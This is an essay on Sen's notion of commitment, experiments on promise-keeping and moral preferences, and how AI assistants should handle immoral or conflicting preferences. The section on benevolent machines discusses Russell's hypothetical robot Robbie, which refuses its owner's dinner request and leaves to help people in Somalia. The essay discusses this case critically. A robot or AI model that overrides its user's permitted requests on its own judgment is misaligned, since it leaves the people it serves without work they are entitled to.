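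Cudd tries to accommodate Sen's claim with "tacit commitments", which regulate people's behaviour without their awareness. Someone who lowers her voice on entering a library may never have made quietness her goal, but the action is still her own. This is plausible for habits and manners, but it doesn't help much with Maya, who knows she has promised and thinks about it on the bus.

Hans Bernhard Schmid proposes instead that people can act on goals that belong to a group. According to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid 2005), he thinks Sen's claim makes perfect sense for such goals. When Maya and Tom carry a wardrobe downstairs together, getting it down is *their* goal, and Maya may not have it as a separate goal of her own. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma could likewise ask what they should do together. But people also keep promises to those they share no project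 with, such as a dying relative, so shared goals can't explain every commitment.

In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), from the same symposium, Sen argues that a person can follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals include other people's good. He argues that living in a society gives people reasons to take account of each other's goals. He also replied to his critics in *Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid 2007), the volume that grew out of the debate.

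Sen's most vivid answer to Pettit is an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are enjoying the sunshine in a window seat on a plane when the man next to you asks you to pull down the shade so he can see his computer game better. You think the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, but you pull down the shade. Sen says that you accept a limit on the pursuit of your own goals because other people have theirs. In his view, you have not adopted the man's goal, which you think is a waste of his time, and you are not pursuing your own, since you wanted the sun.

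### How much of the dispute is about words

In *Rational Fools*, Sen says that he has no strong views on the correct use of "preference", but he objects to economists who use two definitions at once. It is trivial that people choose what they prefer if "she prefers *x*" means that she chooses *x*, but not if it means that *x* is better for her. Someone who switches from the first meaning to the second can appear to have shown, without any evidence, that people always choose what is best for them.

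Hausman agrees with Sen that choices do not define preferences, and he accepts that preferences are complex, incomplete and dependent on context. He objects that Sen uses several notions of preference where one would do, provided that economists study the factors that shape it. Sen can say that Maya acted from commitment and against her preference, meaning that the concert would have been better for her. Hausman can say that her commitment shaped her preference, meaning her overall ranking. They agree about what she did and why, so this part of the dispute is largely about words.

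The dispute with Pettit is partly verbal too. If a goal is whatever an intentional action aims at, then the passenger had the goal of pulling down the shade, and Sen's claim is false by definition. Sen could object that this definition protects the link between choice and goals from counterexamples, just as revealed preference protected the link between choice and self-interest.

But the passenger's case also raises the factual question of what she cares about. If she had made her neighbour's enjoyment of the game her goal, she would probably offer to pull down the shade before he asked, and might suggest that he turn up his screen's brightness. If she were following a rule of granting reasonable requests, she would do neither. Observers could tell these patterns of behaviour apart. A utility function can represent either, if it distinguishes complying with a request from bringing about the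 same result unasked. Her behaviour can therefore count against a particular account of what she cares about, but it can't show that she had no preference in Hausman's sense.

The experiments can show whether people respond to a promise, to someone's disappointment or to the name of an option, but they also usually can't show that people act against their preferences. When a result refutes a model in which people care only about certain things, a modeller can usually add another preference to account for it.

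### Keeping a promise and disappointing someone

Maya might keep her promise because she thinks it binds her, or because Tom is counting on her and she would hate to let him down. These motives are hard to separate in ordinary life, because making a promise also leads the other person to expect that it will be kept.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied pairs of anonymous players. Player A could opt out, in which case both got 5 dollars, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or take 10 dollars and roll a die that gave A 12 dollars with a probability of 5/6 and otherwise nothing. Rolling was worth 10 dollars to A on average. An A who got nothing could not tell whether B had kept the 14 dollars or had rolled and been unlucky, so B had little reason to worry about being found out.

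In one version, B could first send A a written message, and many Bs used it to promise to roll. Nothing enforced these promises. The main results were:

| | No message | Message from B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 42 |
| A trusted B | 56% | 74% |
| B chose to roll | 44% | 67% |
| A trusted B and B chose to roll | 20% | 50% |

The messages didn't change the amounts of money, so they should have made no difference if players cared only about money or only about how it was divided. The results count against both kinds of model, but the samples are small. If messages had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between 44% and 67% about one time in 27.

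Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt. They asked the Bs what they thought the As expected, and Bs who believed that the As expected more were more likely to roll. On this explanation, a promise works by raising A's expectations, which makes B feel worse about disappointing them. But B's intention to cooperate might instead explain the belief, because people who intend to cooperate often assume that others expect it.

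Christoph Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of promises from that of expectations. Pairs of participants exchanged messages before learning which of them would decide about the money. Half of the deciders then got a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the new partner did not know about it. So a decider might face someone who expected money because of a promise somebody else had made.

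When participants had made the promise to their partner themselves, 73% rolled, but only 54% did when somebody else had made it. The switch should make no difference if people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, so this result counts against the hypothesis that promises work only by raising expectations. It fits the idea that Maya owes Tom her help because she promised him. If Nell had made the promise, Tom would still be waiting by the van, but Maya wouldn't be breaking her word by staying away.

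In *Promises and Expectations*, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) varied recipients' expectations without changing the promises. After participants had exchanged promises, a chance device could prevent someone from keeping a promise. This was more likely in some pairs than in others, so some recipients had better grounds for expecting the money. Among people who were able to keep their promises, those whose partners had better grounds for expecting the money kept them more often.

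This is evidence against the opposite hypothesis, that people keep their word regardless of what anyone expects. Ederer and Stremitzer propose roughly that people care especially about expectations they have created themselves by promising. That would make the two experiments compatible, because Vanberg's participants with new partners had not created those partners' expectations.

Later studies complicate the picture without overturning it:

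- In *Bare Promises* (2010), Charness and Dufwenberg let participants send only a ready-made promise. It had much less effect than messages people wrote themselves, so the mere words "I promise" seem to do little.
- Dorothee Mischkowski, Rebecca Stone and Alexander Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, asked people how they would act in imagined situations. They found an effect of promises, a separate effect of expectations, and an additional effect when a promise had created the expectations. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do with real money.
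- Giovanni Di Bartolomeo, Martin Dufwenberg and Stefano Papa, in *Promises and Partner-Switch* (2023), point out that Vanberg's participants exchanged messages before they knew their roles. Many may therefore have made an agreement ("I'll roll if it's me, and you do the same") rather than a one-sided promise like Maya's.

A richer preference model can fit all these results. Vanberg himself concludes that people have a preference for keeping promises. The modeller can add an aversion to breaking one's word and another to disappointing people's expectations, and make the second stronger when one's own promise caused those expectations.

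Reluctance to disappoint people may be a moral motive, as reluctance to break one's word is. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong largely because the person who made it deliberately led someone else to rely on it. If he is right, Ederer and Stremitzer's participants may have been responding to what makes promise-breaking wrong. The experiment shows that they responded to reliance, but not whether they thought "she is relying on me, so I owe it to her" or only wanted to avoid feeling guilty.

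### Choosing not to know

People who help others at their own expense seem to care what happens to them. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In their basic game, a participant chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger:

- Option A gave the participant 6 dollars and the stranger 1 dollar.
- Option B gave each of them 5 dollars.

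Of 19 participants, 14 (74%) chose B. They gave up a dollar so that the stranger would have 4 dollars more.

In another version, participants knew that A would give them 6 dollars and B would give them 5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as in the basic game or swapped, so that A gave the stranger 5 and B gave the stranger 1. Participants could click a button to find out for free. Of 32 participants, 14 (44%) did not click. Among the 16 for whom the payoffs were the same as in the basic game, only 6 (38%) chose B.

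This is puzzling if people care about the stranger's payoff in a fixed way. Suppose a participant values each dollar for the stranger half as much as a dollar for herself. In the basic game, A is worth 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 to her and B is worth 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so she chooses B. In the second game, she can do the following:

1. If she doesn't click and chooses A, she gets 6.5 or 8.5 with equal probability, which is worth 7.5 on average.
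2. If she doesn't click and chooses B, she gets 7.5 or 5.5, which is worth 6.5 on average.
3. If she clicks, she can choose B in the first case and A in the second, and get 7.5 or 8.5. This is worth 8 on average.

Someone with a stable concern for what others receive should click to see how her choice affects them. But many people who would choose the fair division when they can see the consequences seem willing to remain ignorant and take the extra dollar. These results count against the hypothesis that generous choices come mainly from such a concern.

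With so few participants, the exact percentages are unreliable, but later research has confirmed the general pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 22 articles with 6,531 participants. When participants could avoid learning how their choices would affect others, 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information automatically. Those who chose to find out were about 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than those who were simply told, presumably because people who care more are more likely to look. Some of those who didn't look may have been inattentive or lazy rather than looking for an excuse.

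A preference model can account for this by including what the participant knows in the description of the outcome. Someone may dislike taking 6 dollars when she knows that it leaves the stranger with 1, but not mind when she only suspects it. This also suggests that she cares about how she appears to herself. She satisfies her preferences better by not clicking.

The same pattern is evidence about moral motives. If Maya were acting on Tom's need, she would want to know whether he needed her. Suppose she had made no promise, and on Saturday morning she left a message from Tom unopened because it might be a request for help. She might sincerely say that she always helps friends who ask, and she might have helped Tom every time he reached her. Her avoidance would still show that she was protecting her sense of being a good friend at Tom's expense. But more than half of the participants in the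 experiment did click, so the result is not evidence that nobody acts on other people's needs.

### Doing what has the name of being right

In *Do the Right Thing*, Valerio Capraro and David Rand (2018) tested whether people who behave generously care about particular outcomes, such as equality, or about doing whatever they think is right. Participants chose between an option that gave everyone the same amount and one that gave people more in total but divided it unequally. Labels presented the equal option as morally right to some participants and the option with the larger total as right to others. Both groups faced the same payoffs.

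Participants also played a separate game, either a prisoner's dilemma or a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. People who chose the division the labels favoured were more generous or cooperative in the separate game, whether the labels favoured equality or efficiency.

Neither a fixed taste for equality nor a fixed taste for efficiency can explain the reversal. Capraro and Rand conclude that many people have a general preference for doing what they think is right. A sceptic could reply that the labels told participants what the experimenters hoped to see, and that people who like to please experimenters also like to appear generous. The results don't exclude this, although the separate games had no such labels.

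If Capraro and Rand are right, their participants are motivated by a concern with rightness itself, the motive that Johnson King defends and Arpaly thinks unnecessary for moral worth. The experiment also shows a danger of that motive. A label is at best a weak reason to think that an option is right, and people who followed it may have resembled Ron, who refrains from murder because of a false principle about whom he may kill.

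Economists can add a preference for doing right to a utility function, but they can't use it to predict choices until they know what a person thinks is right in each situation. They can't infer this from the payoffs, because the labels changed people's choices while the payoffs stayed the same. They have to ask people for their moral judgements or find out what the labels mean to them.

### A fine that made parents late

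When parents collect their children late from day care, a teacher has to stay behind. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, tested what happens when a centre charges parents for being late. They counted late arrivals at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than 3 US dollars, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four did not introduce a fine.

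The fine made more parents late. Late arrivals at the six centres that introduced it rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level, but did not rise like this at the other centres. Lateness stayed high after the six centres abolished the fine in week 17.

This result counts against the simple hypothesis that a penalty reduces an activity if everything else stays the same. One explanation is that the fine did change something else, because a parent who came late had been imposing on a teacher's goodwill and was now buying a service at a low price.

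A richer preference model can represent this easily. Suppose that an extra 15 minutes is worth 20 shekels to a parent, and that imposing on the teacher feels as bad as losing 25. She comes on time, because being late is worth 20 − 25 = −5. If paying the 10-shekel fine removes her sense of imposing, being late is worth 20 − 10 = 10. If that sense doesn't return when the fine ends, being late is worth the full 20, which would explain why lateness stayed high. But the modeller knew to remove the 25 shekels for imposing only because the parents' behaviour had already changed. To predict that change, a model would have to specify when payment cancels an obligation.

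Gneezy and Rustichini also discuss an explanation that doesn't involve obligation. Parents may not have known what a centre would do if they were often late, and some may have feared that it would expel their child. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and abolishing it didn't bring the fear back. On this explanation, purely self-interested parents could have behaved the same way. The experiment shows that small penalties can backfire, but not which explanation is correct.

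To distinguish them, we would need evidence of how parents understood the fine, such as whether they still apologized to the teacher when they came late. Payment doesn't always cancel an obligation. If Tom had told his friends that anyone who dropped out could pay £20 towards a removal man, Maya could go to the concert and send him the money without wronging him. But if he hadn't offered this, and she left £20 on his doormat on her way to the concert, she would still owe him an apology.

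## What an AI system should do when preferences are immoral or in conflict

Economists can stop once they find out why people keep promises, but the developers of an AI assistant also have to decide how it should use what it learns about people. Knowing whether a machine can model a person's moral reasons doesn't settle whether it should aim to satisfy her preferences.

Suppose Maya decides on Friday that she wants to hear the concert after all. She asks her digital assistant to write to Tom that her aunt is ill and she has to spend Saturday with her. The assistant might use an excellent model of everyone's moral reasons to lie well. Its model includes Tom's view that a serious need outweighs a promise, so it could make the illness sound serious. A much cruder assistant, with no model of why promises matter, might refuse because its developers had trained it not to help people deceive their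 friends.

### Objections to maximizing preference satisfaction

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction of people's preferences. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, suspects it is close to the default view among leading figures in AI. His main example is Russell's *Human Compatible*, which he reads as taking this view for granted. Under this view, ethics would consist of predicting what people prefer and optimizing for it, and Tasioulas thinks the objections to this are fatal.

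One objection is that adding up preferences can override people's rights. Tasioulas asks why the Romans shouldn't have fed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators wanted to watch. Suppose each spectator gains 1 unit of satisfaction from the show and each victim loses 10,000. A crowd of 50,000 would then justify killing four people. Most of us think the victims have a right to live that doesn't weaken as the crowd grows.

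Tasioulas objects that many preferences express racism, sexism or other prejudices, rest on false information, or have adapted to oppression. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. A machine that gave them what they asked for would give them less than it gave people who grew up in comfort. Gabriel adds that people have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and that counting these could restrict other people's freedom.

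Tasioulas's most general objection is that in ethics we ask what our preferences should be, so we can't treat them as the final measure of value. He acknowledges that some philosophers have repaired preference utilitarianism to deal with the other difficulties. But if those repairs depend on a view about what people should prefer, the general objection still stands.

He is less fair to Russell, who presents his three principles as a way to keep control of machines and raises several of these difficulties himself.

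Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics that recognizes many values, some of which can't be measured on a common scale. It also values how people reach decisions and their participation in them. For example, he thinks we would lose something if robots sentenced criminals, even if their sentences were less biased than human judges' sentences. On a view like this, it matters how Maya gets out of her promise. Tom might have let her off if she had asked, but by lying she takes that decision away from him.

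### Mistaken and antisocial preferences

Harsanyi had already made some of these repairs. He thought morality should count a person's true preferences, meaning those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was calm. He later called these informed preferences and gave the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong medicine but whose informed preference is for the medicine that works. He also disregarded preferences he called spurious, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable.

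The person's own judgement is still the final authority. If an addict decides after careful thought that he wants to give up his drug, that is his informed preference, even if he keeps giving in to the craving. Harsanyi also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred pain to being unable to think clearly. An AI system designed to treat comfort as every patient's strongest preference would have been wrong about Freud.

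Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that leaving out rash or excited choices makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. An assistant could threaten Maya's liberty by concluding that she would want to help Tom if she thought about it calmly, and telling him that she is looking forward to Saturday. This resembles Wright's worry about machines that manipulate people into what they "really want".

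Better information doesn't correct every preference that Tasioulas objects to. Someone who has adapted to oppression may know all the facts and still want very little, and a well-informed person can be cruel. Harsanyi therefore also excludes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. He argues that our obligations to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi still counts sadists as members of the moral community, but he excludes the hostile part of their personality from it.

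Harsanyi might have tried to justify excluding malicious preferences by appealing to preferences alone, arguing that people's preferences are better satisfied overall under a rule that ignores malice. He defends keeping promises in a similar way. But to compare the rules, we have to decide whether to count sadists' satisfaction. If we count it, enough sadists could make it better to allow cruelty. If we don't, we have assumed the exclusion we set out to justify.

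Harsanyi excludes sadistic preferences by appealing to goodwill, but this appeal relies on a prior moral judgement about which preferences deserve weight. Someone who simply wanted a sadist to have whatever he preferred would want him to enjoy his cruelty too. Goodwill rules this out only if it already includes respect for the victim.

This doesn't make Harsanyi's theory inconsistent. He held that a person's own preferences determine what is good *for her*, which leaves open what other people owe her. He saw his exclusion as a special case of the philosopher Leonard Nelson's proposal to disregard all illegitimate interests. He noted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for which interests are illegitimate. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left the problem for another occasion.

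The lack of a criterion would matter in practice. Suppose Tom finds out about the concert and resents Maya for lying to him. Resentment is on Harsanyi's list, but few people would want a machine to disregard Tom's. Similarly, an employee who wants a colleague to earn less may be envious, or may think it unfair that the colleague earns more for the same work. The employee prefers the same outcome in both cases, so a machine needs a standard of fairness to decide whether that preference should count.

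Maya's request would pass Harsanyi's test, because she bears Tom no malice. With the numbers used earlier, going to the concert gives a total of 12 (10 for her and 2 for Tom) and helping gives 11. If a kind but false excuse hurts Tom less than the truth and leaves him with 3, lying has the highest total, 13.

A preference utilitarian can reply that Tom wants his friends to be honest with him, and that a lie frustrates this preference even if he never finds out. If that frustration counts as −4, lying scores only 9 and canceling honestly is best. Under Harsanyi's own rule about promises, Maya should help Tom. But an assistant that calculated the best message case by case would write the lie whenever the deception mattered less to Tom than the hurt it spared him (1 in this example).

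Excluding malice also doesn't secure the rights Tasioulas has in mind. If the Roman spectators bore the Christians no ill will and simply enjoyed watching the lions, their preferences would count in full. Harsanyi again relies on rules here, arguing that people are better off with stable rights that nobody may infringe for an immediate gain, except in very rare cases, because people can plan their lives around such rights. This would probably protect the Christians, but only because protecting them satisfies more preferences in the long run.

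### The robot that leaves to help strangers

In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell treats it as an open question whether machines should simply ignore antisocial preferences (sadism, envy, resentment and malice). But in slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), he proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy.

He also describes a problem with machines that are too benevolent. Harriet comes home after a long day without lunch and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Harriet may be proud of her robot, but she wonders why she spent so much money on it.

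Russell asks whether anybody would buy such a machine, but there is also the moral question of whether Robbie was right to leave. If a robot should satisfy everyone's preferences impartially, it was. By the same standard, Harriet should perhaps have gone too. Harsanyi thinks this demands too much of people, so he assigns a utility, V, to free choice. If the best act has a utility of 10 and reading a novel has 7, a person may read the novel as long as V is at least 3. This excuses Harriet but not Robbie, because Robbie has no desire for free time. Harriet's wish to decide what her robot does would also count, but perhaps not enough to outweigh a famine.

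A robot that served only Harriet would make her dinner, but it would also write lies for her. Most buyers would presumably want a robot that puts its owner first within limits, and those limits have to come from something other than the owner's preferences.

Preferences can also conflict when people share a machine. Russell's slides cite a result by Andrew Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai that when people disagree about the future, an efficient policy gives more weight to those whose predictions come true. Suppose Maya and Tom share a robot on Sunday. She is 90% sure the day will be dry, and he is 90% sure it will rain. Both would rather give the robot to whoever is right about the weather than split its time equally, because each expects to be right. If it rains, Tom gets the robot all day, even if Maya needs it more. Both preferred this agreement beforehand, but that doesn't make the result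 fair.

When critics charge that Russell's approach neglects something important, he can reply that people's preferences already include it. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says that people don't want to become so dependent on machines that they lose their abilities and autonomy. A machine that satisfied their preferences would therefore protect their autonomy. A defender can say the same about rights, since people want those too.

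This works for anything people care about strongly enough. But Russell writes in BBC Science Focus that well-designed machines should insist that humans remain responsible for their own wellbeing, even though short-sighted people may disagree. He could say that the machines would be serving those people's long-term preferences, but somebody would still have to judge that these should take priority over their short-term ones.

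### Altruism and the duty to help

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar problem for people who want to help others impartially. They can do what they think is good for others, or what those others want. Carlsmith says he would be angry if someone who wanted to help him sent him on a luxury cruise instead of making a wonderful future for humanity more likely, even if he would never see that future. They would have promoted his welfare, in the usual sense, but ignored what he cares about more. He thinks this should especially trouble people who believe that values depend on attitudes, because they can't claim to know what is objectively best for him.

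Giving people whatever they would want on reflection could require an altruist to cause suffering. Carlsmith imagines a huge number of sadists who want there to be suffering in a patch of desert they will never see. If there were enough of them, an altruist who followed preferences would have to cause it. She could refuse to count the sadists' preferences, but then she would be imposing her own values on others, which she had followed preferences to avoid. Carlsmith concludes that altruists can't avoid relying on their own views about what is worth giving, though they should go a long way towards helping people on their own terms. He rejects the sadists' preferences, as Harsanyi does, but is more explicit that this depends on the altruist's own values.

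Maya owes Tom the afternoon of help she promised him, and neither kind of altruism amounts to that. An altruist can look for other people to help if the first ones don't want what she offers, but Maya can't keep her promise by helping a more appreciative neighbour. Tom might prefer £500 to her help, but she doesn't owe him whatever he wants most.

A duty to help someone in need also differs from a duty to satisfy his preferences. If Tom had sprained his wrist, his injury would be a reason to carry his boxes, even if he would be more pleased by a rare stamp for his collection. An assistant designed only to maximize Tom's satisfaction might instead send him a good bottle of wine with an excuse for not helping.

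### Six possible aims for an assistant

Gabriel distinguishes six things that developers might align an AI system with. They lead to different treatments of Maya's request:

| Aim | What the assistant tries to do | What happens to the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what Maya literally tells it | It writes that her aunt is ill. |
| Expressed intentions | what she means it to do | It writes a convincing message and leaves out details Tom could check. |
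| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | It writes the message if she has usually chosen pleasure over honesty. |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | It warns her that Tom's sister will be at the concert, and writes the message if she would still want it. |
| Interests | what is objectively good for her | It weighs the concert against the risk to her friendship. |
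| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | It refuses if the relevant values condemn the lie. |

With any of the first five aims, the assistant might write the lie, because Tom matters only to the extent that Maya cares about him or needs his friendship. Gabriel makes a similar point about interests when he argues that I'm not entitled to steal just because stealing may be good for me. He thinks alignment with values is the most promising of the six aims, because moral principles can leave people free to direct their machines while ruling out harm to others.

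The sixth aim doesn't specify whose values count, and Smart and colleagues found in their 2026 review that alignment papers rarely do. If Maya thinks small lies between friends are harmless, an assistant that followed her values would write the excuse.

Gabriel doesn't think developers should answer it by finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines. Even if they found it, they couldn't expect to persuade everyone, because reasonable people disagree about values. They would be imposing their morality on others. He therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements, and considers three ways of finding them:

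- **Shared principles.** People who disagree about religion and philosophy may still agree on human rights, for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support mainly forbid serious harms, and they offer little guidance about a false excuse.
- **A veil of ignorance.** People could choose principles for AI without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off. Since they wouldn't know whether they would be sending excuses or receiving them, they might also forbid assistants to write lies that get people out of promises.
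- **Social choice.** People could vote on principles or combine their views in some other way. A majority might find false excuses convenient, and Gabriel notes that every method of combining rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

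Tasioulas doubts that fairness can replace moral truth, because how we should respond to reasonable disagreement is itself an ethical question. Gabriel's approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which some people reject. So it depends on a moral judgement, but one that many people with different moral views can share.

### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, more narrowly, that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

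They argue that developers already do something like this. When raters compare a chatbot's answers, they usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would enjoy most. Their judgments are evidence about a standard, and training makes the chatbot follow it more closely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use copyright to illustrate the difference between following norms and adding up preferences. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories, and if developers simply counted their votes, the chatbot would do so. But copyright holders could reasonably object, so it might be right to give them a veto. Tom is in a similar position, because he doesn't use Maya's assistant but has a strong interest in whether he can believe the messages it writes.

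On their account, a good assistant supports its user's values and also respects other people. If someone wants to harm another person out of anger, the assistant might try to dissuade him, and it might refuse a direct request to do so. This gives a sensible answer in Robbie's case. As a household robot, Robbie should make Harriet's dinner and refuse to hurt strangers for her, but its role doesn't require it to leave for Somalia.

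The answer is less clear for the excuse. A lie about an aunt does Tom little harm, and human secretaries have long told callers that the boss is in a meeting. Still, people who sometimes break promises and sometimes rely on them would have good reason to agree that assistants shouldn't invent family emergencies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to rely on what people would agree to when real negotiations would be impractical, though developers could easily mistake their own opinions for such an agreement.

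Negotiated norms can also be unjust if some parties are much more powerful than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the agreement to be fair, and they lean towards requiring that norms be justifiable to everyone affected. Setting the conditions for a fair agreement requires moral judgement too.

Harsanyi could reply that a rule utilitarian would choose much the same norms, because people's preferences are better satisfied when assistants follow those norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that this justification may be possible, but they think people are more likely to agree on norms than on a common scale for everyone's preferences. That seems right in this case, since Maya and Tom could agree that assistants shouldn't invent sick relatives even if they didn't agree on how much a concert is worth.

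Norms for the role would also limit what the assistant may do to Maya. It could refuse to write the lie, but telling Tom about it would breach her confidence. It could also offer to write that she has a ticket for Saturday and would love to go, but will come if he can't manage without her. This would be honest and tactful, and would show the respect for the other person that Edelman and colleagues described in 2025. If Tom says he can manage, Maya is free to go to the concert. If he says he can't, she, not the assistant, should decide whether to keep her promise.

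## Preference models enlarged to include promises, norms and duties

Many economists and computer scientists agree that a plain ranking of options leaves out too much about a promise, but they extend preference models rather than abandon them. Some rank preference rankings themselves, some add moral terms to the utility function, and some give a learning system a memory of what it has promised.

### Rankings of rankings

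People can have preferences about their own preferences. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who wants his drug but also wants not to want it. This second-order desire puts him on one side of his own conflict, because he wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. Maya can likewise long for the concert but want to be moved by her concern for Tom.

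Sen made a related proposal to economists in the 1970s. He suggested ordering the rankings a person might act on from less to more moral, and called the result a meta-ranking. Suppose Maya can go to the concert without telling Tom, go after finding someone to replace her, or help him herself. She could rank these options in at least three ways:

- **By enjoyment:** go without telling him, find a replacement, help.
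- **By sympathy:** find a replacement, help, go without telling him.
- **By obligation:** help, find a replacement, go without telling him.

If Maya thinks the ranking by obligation is the most moral and the ranking by enjoyment the least, a model that includes this meta-ranking can represent her belief that she is choosing badly when she sneaks off to the concert. A single ranking couldn't represent the same belief in the patient who refused treatment out of fear. The meta-ranking also shows that acting from sympathy would be an improvement, even if Maya can't bring herself to do her duty.

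But the meta-ranking doesn't determine which ranking she will act on, so an economist needs further assumptions to predict her choice. It is also unclear why preferences about preferences should have special authority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is just one more desire. A salesman may wish that his conscience troubled him less, but that wish doesn't make cheating better. A meta-ranking expresses Maya's duty only if she orders the rankings by a moral standard rather than by convenience.

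### Guilt and the cost of breaking a norm

Most economists who want to include morality keep a single ranking and add a term to the utility function. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, review many such functions. In some of them, a person's utility depends on what other people believe. Guilt aversion is an example. Suppose, as before, that helping is worth 6 to Maya and the concert 10, and that letting Tom down costs her up to 8 in guilt, in proportion to how strongly she thinks he expects her. If she thinks he gives her coming a probability of *q*, then

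U(concert) = 10 − 8q,

and she helps if *q* is above 1/2. At 0.9 the concert is worth only 2.8. If Tom releases her, *q* falls to 0 and she can enjoy the concert.

This works in the ordinary case, but *q* can also fall for reasons that shouldn't release Maya from her promise. If her sister tells Tom by mistake that Maya isn't coming, Maya's guilt disappears although her promise still stands. And if she has let Tom down so often that he gives her only a 40% chance of turning up, the concert is worth 6.8 and she goes to it. In this model, her promises bind her less if she has been unreliable.

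A fixed cost for breaking a norm avoids both problems. Steven Levitt and John List proposed adding a moral cost or benefit to the utility of money:

U(a) = v(π(a)) + m(a),

where π(a) is the money that act *a* brings, *v* is the utility of that money, and m(a) is the moral term. The experiments on promises suggest that people respond both to having promised and to the other person's expectations, so a modeller might want both terms.

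To avoid choosing m(a) to fit whatever people do, economists have looked for independent ways to measure it. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked participants to rate how socially appropriate each option was, and paid them for guessing the most common answer. When List let people give some of their money to a stranger, about 70% gave something. When they could also take a dollar from the stranger, the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20% took the dollar. Krupka and Weber's ratings can explain this puzzling change, because participants considered giving nothing far less inappropriate when taking was possible. The moral term therefore depends on the menu, as it did for the guest and the last apple.

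A person's own standards can differ from what she thinks others approve of. Capraro and colleagues imagine a vegan who can buy a steak for 5 dollars or a vegan meal for 10. She may buy the vegan meal even if she believes that most people find the steak perfectly appropriate. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) therefore uses personal norms instead of social norms, and a later function by Zvonimir Bašić and Eugenio Verrina has a term for each kind of norm. Suppose Maya's friends rate cancelling by text at −1, she rates it at −3, and she multiplies both ratings by 2. The concert is worth 8 to her with the social term alone, so she cancels, but only 2 with both terms, so she helps.

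Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider's model shows how a promise could enter such a function. Their participants played games in which each could contribute money, and in some rounds they could first agree on an amount. Contributions rose after agreements. Kessler and Leider explain this by supposing that an agreement raises the norm and that people dislike falling short of it. If Maya's promise raises the norm from zero hours of help to four, and each missing hour lowers her utility by 2, then staying away lowers it by 8 and leaving an hour early lowers it by 2.

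Claims about how much a person cares about norms also need independent evidence. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov had participants walk a figure past five traffic lights that each turned red as the figure approached. Every second of waiting cost participants money, and they were free to walk on. Those who waited longer also gave more in other games. This is good evidence for a general tendency to follow rules, but someone who stops at a pointless red light may simply be obedient, which is a different motive from Maya's.

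Kjell Arne Brekke, Snorre Kverndokk and Karine Nyborg's model specifies when payment cancels an obligation, which the explanation of the day-care fines left open. It assumes that people compare their effort with a moral ideal, which they find by asking what would be best for everyone. If a person can pay a fee for somebody else to do the work, and the fee is less than her free time is worth to her, her ideal effort falls to zero. So if £20 hires a replacement and Maya values her afternoon at more than £20, she can pay and go with a clear conscience. This excuses her too easily, because the model includes the cost of the replacement but not whether Tom agreed to one.

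### Alger and Weibull's universal rule

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's *homo moralis* (2013) partly asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. If she does *x* and the other person does *y*, her utility is

U(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x).

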